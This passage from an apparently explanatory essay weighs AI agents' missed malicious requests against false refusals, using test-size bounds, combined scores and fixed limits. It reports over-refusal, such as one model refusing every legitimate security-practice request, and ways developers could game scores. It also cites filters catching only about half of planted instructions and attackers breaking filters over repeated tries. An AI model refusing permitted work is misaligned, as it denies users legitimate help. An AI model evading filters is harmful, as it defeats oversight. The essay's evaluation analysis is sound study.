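or four times its miss rate. AgentHarm's refusal judge would still record these runs as refusals, so R would keep its 99% refusal rate on malicious requests. But its advantage over Q has shrunk from four percentage points of harm to one. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a miss now has to cost about 18,000, not 4,500, before R is the best choice.

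Partial completion can also be deliberate, as with OpenAI's safe completions. Suppose that 300 of the requests are ambiguous and three of those come from people who mean harm. Refusing them all adds 297 penalty points, one for each harmless request, and answering them all adds three times the penalty for a miss. Partial answers that keep 60% of the usefulness and carry 5% of the harm add about 119 points plus 0.15 times the penalty for a miss. They are the best of the three options if that penalty is between about 42 and 1,190 points, but a scheme that recorded only refusal or compliance would leave them out.

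### How many tests a claim needs

An agent that has no misses in *n* independent tests could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3/*n*, the same 95% upper bound as for false alarms. If the true miss rate is *x*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *x*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*nx*) when *x* is small, and this falls to 5% when *nx* is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when a report lists no complications.

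*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%, or about one in 174. To support the claim that an agent misses fewer than one malicious request in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a miss.

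Agent R could rarely prove its own miss rate this way. A bound of 1% takes about 300 clean tests, and an agent that truly misses 1% has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a miss. Small tests also can't reliably separate the three agents. If each faced 100 malicious requests and missed exactly the expected number, the 95% intervals would be:

| | Misses in 100 tests | 95% interval | Misses in 1,000 tests | 95% interval |
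|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent R | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Agent Q | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Agent D | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 100 | 8.2% to 12.0% |

With 100 tests, R might miss as many malicious requests as Q, in which case its extra false refusals would bring no benefit. With 1,000 tests, the intervals no longer overlap, but the miss cost at which R overtakes Q is still uncertain. The extreme ends of both intervals give a range of about 3,000 to 9,500.

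These calculations assume independent tests, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts. If the prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's formula implies that 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Testers also need to state what they counted. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't tell from this how often a single response was harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

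Testing can also miss new kinds of failure even when the bound on known failures is low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bound on the chance that the next input will produce a failure unlike any seen so far. The bound holds throughout testing with high probability, so the tester can keep testing until the bound falls below a chosen limit. It assumes that all test inputs come from the same distribution.

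### What published scores would choose

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine safety and usefulness. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026) multiplies an agent's success rate at finding security flaws by the share of requests it doesn't refuse. The researchers measured both rates on harmless practice servers, which appeared under real web addresses in the refusal test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74%, while GPT-5.2 scored zero because it refused every request.

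This product measures only usefulness, so an agent loses no points for never refusing. Jones and colleagues warn that Gemini's high score reflects a general reluctance to refuse, which also makes it riskier. They therefore tested refusals separately on real websites to which they had added vulnerable pages. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of those requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused every request involving the practice servers, refused none. The two tests differ in realism as well as target, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure how well a model distinguishes between targets, but it does show that refusals on one set can be a poor predictor of refusals on another.

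*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) scores agents on AgentHarm by taking the harmonic mean of their score on benign tasks and 1 minus their harm score. A harmonic mean is pulled towards the lower of two numbers, so an agent can't make up for dangerous behaviour by being helpful, or for being unhelpful by being safe. All the defences in that study made agents refuse more benign tasks.

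Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, built a measure called GuardedJoint for agents that may be using a malicious tool. With both rates in percentage points, it is

GuardedJoint = 100 − 2 × (malicious actions accepted) − 1.5 × (normal actions rejected)

with a minimum of zero. An agent that accepts everything or rejects everything therefore scores zero.

Applied to the three agents, these formulas give different rankings. The table assumes that the agents succeed at every legitimate task they attempt.

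| Measure | R | D | Q, if questions are free | Q, if questions count as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success × non-refusal | 80% | 99% | 99% | 89% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| GuardedJoint | 68 | 78.5 | 88.5 | 73.5 |

None of these scores uses a base rate, but GuardedJoint, like Youden's J, still implies how much worse a miss is than a false refusal at any given base rate. It gives a percentage point of misses 4/3 the weight of a percentage point of false refusals. If one action in 1,000 is malicious, that makes a miss about 1,300 times as bad as a false refusal, but if one in ten is malicious, a miss is only 12 times as bad. Yan and colleagues describe their weight as an assumption about deployment, report that their main ranking stays stable when they vary it, and publish the two error rates alongside the score. An operator can use those rates to reweigh the errors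 for a different base rate.

Jawad and colleagues cap the rate of missed attacks and then let through as many benign messages as possible, so they don't have to choose a penalty. In a test of attacks hidden in documents, they set miss-rate limits of 10%, 20% and 30% for a filter running on GPT-5.4-mini. The filter stayed within each limit and let through 78%, 85% and 89% of benign messages, respectively. Their simpler method, which writes all the candidate instructions before checking any of them, found none it could certify in four of 12 settings. Finding none is still useful, because the operator learns that the test can't support the claim.

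With 1,000 malicious tests per agent, a limit of 3% would leave only R. A limit of 7% would also admit Q, which would win because it refuses fewer legitimate requests. A limit is easy to apply because these choices don't depend on the base rate, but it can add many false refusals for each miss it prevents. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, tightening the limit from 7% to 3% prevents 0.4 misses per 10,000 requests and adds about 1,900 false refusals.

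### Objections to a combined score

*M* is a value judgement, but so is a developer's choice to report only refusals of harmful requests, which gives false refusals no weight. Stating a range for *M* lets others disagree with it. *M* also doesn't need to be precise, since at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 anyone who sets it between 200 and 4,500 should choose Q. Linder and colleagues similarly let each organisation set its final refusal policy according to its tolerance for risk.

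A more serious difficulty is that the average cost of a miss can depend on rare catastrophes that a test is unlikely to include. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 misses cost 100 units each and the other costs ten million. The average is about 10,100, which makes R the best agent at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. But a test that produced 50 misses would have a 95% chance of including no catastrophic ones. In that case, the tester would estimate an average cost of 100 and choose D.

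*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, but for this reason leaves the result out of its overall reliability score. Its severity weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so four minor violations count as much as one of the worst kind. That scale is far too narrow for an agent that might misname a file or delete a production database, so it matters that the paper treats any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

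The same thing can happen within a single action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) points out that an agent's average error across all the details of its tool calls can stay within budget while errors in the recipient or account number exceed their limit. It sets a separate limit for each type of detail. A tester can likewise set a limit for each type of harm and publish a miss rate for each.

Developers can also game any score. An agent that asked about every request and then did whatever the user confirmed would look cautious if testers stopped each run at the question. This scheme would penalise it 999 units per 10,000 requests for its questions, and more for every malicious user who answered yes. Developers could still choose penalties that favour their own product or train on the test. Kaur recommends publishing the harm categories, sampling method and decision rule before testing, and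 having independent bodies keep some test sets private.

Base rates are often unknown, but a rough range may be enough to choose an agent. If the penalty for a miss is 1,000, Q is the best of the three agents at any base rate between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 220. An operator whose estimates extend beyond that range should report the penalties at both ends of the estimates and collect more data, because no formula can determine which agent is best.

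Uncertainty about the type of attack can matter just as much. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of violations in a curated set and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable cases. On hostile instructions planted in an agent's data, it caught only 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. More tests of the first kind would narrow the interval around 85% but would not reveal the lower catch rate on planted instructions. Kaur argues more generally that a clean test result puts no limit on harm in real use unless there is reason to think the test requests resemble the real ones.

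### When to use a fixed limit

Weighing misses against false refusals suits damage that people can repair and price, such as stale branches and wrongly cancelled jobs. It works badly when one miss could kill many people, because the result depends on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm. Suppose a miss counts as much as one million false refusals and one request in 1,000 is malicious. An agent with no misses in 520 tests could still have an expected harm equal to about 57,000 false refusals per 10,000 requests, while refusing every request would produce 9,990. The agent would need about 3,000 tests without a miss to bring the upper bound on its expected harm down to 9,990, and ten times as many if a miss counted ten times as much.

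For harms like these, the operator should set a maximum and discard any agent that can't be shown to meet it, then use the scores to choose among the rest. The maximum should apply to what an attacker can achieve over repeated attempts, not to single requests. Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts. They tested this by giving an attacker up to 100 tries at each request. A filter certified at the 10% limit missed at most 7%, while one produced by an ordinary optimiser missed 80% after 40 tries.

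Even a very large set of prompts can't verify the strictest limits. Kaur calculates that for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, a run of 100,000 tests with no harm wouldn't halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than half that rate. Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence. If a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. These rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to estimate the 90% rate by having the team attack a model known to be unsafe.

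If testing can't show that an agent will stay within a limit, the operator can remove the access it would need to do the damage, for instance by not giving a coding agent permission to delete a production database. Li and Zhao argue for enforcing such limits in software outside the model, because the model's input often doesn't include what the user has authorised. Permissions help less when the danger is in instructions the agent writes, because a user can carry them out elsewhere.

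Jones and colleagues propose a fixed rule based on the target of a security test. Agents would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, always help with obvious practice systems, and judge everything else by its context. Under this rule, an agent wouldn't have to judge claims of authorisation that it can't check, but it would also turn away a hospital's own security team. Linder and colleagues suggest giving users wider access after a provider verifies their identity, which would let the hospital's team work while keeping the rule for anonymous users.
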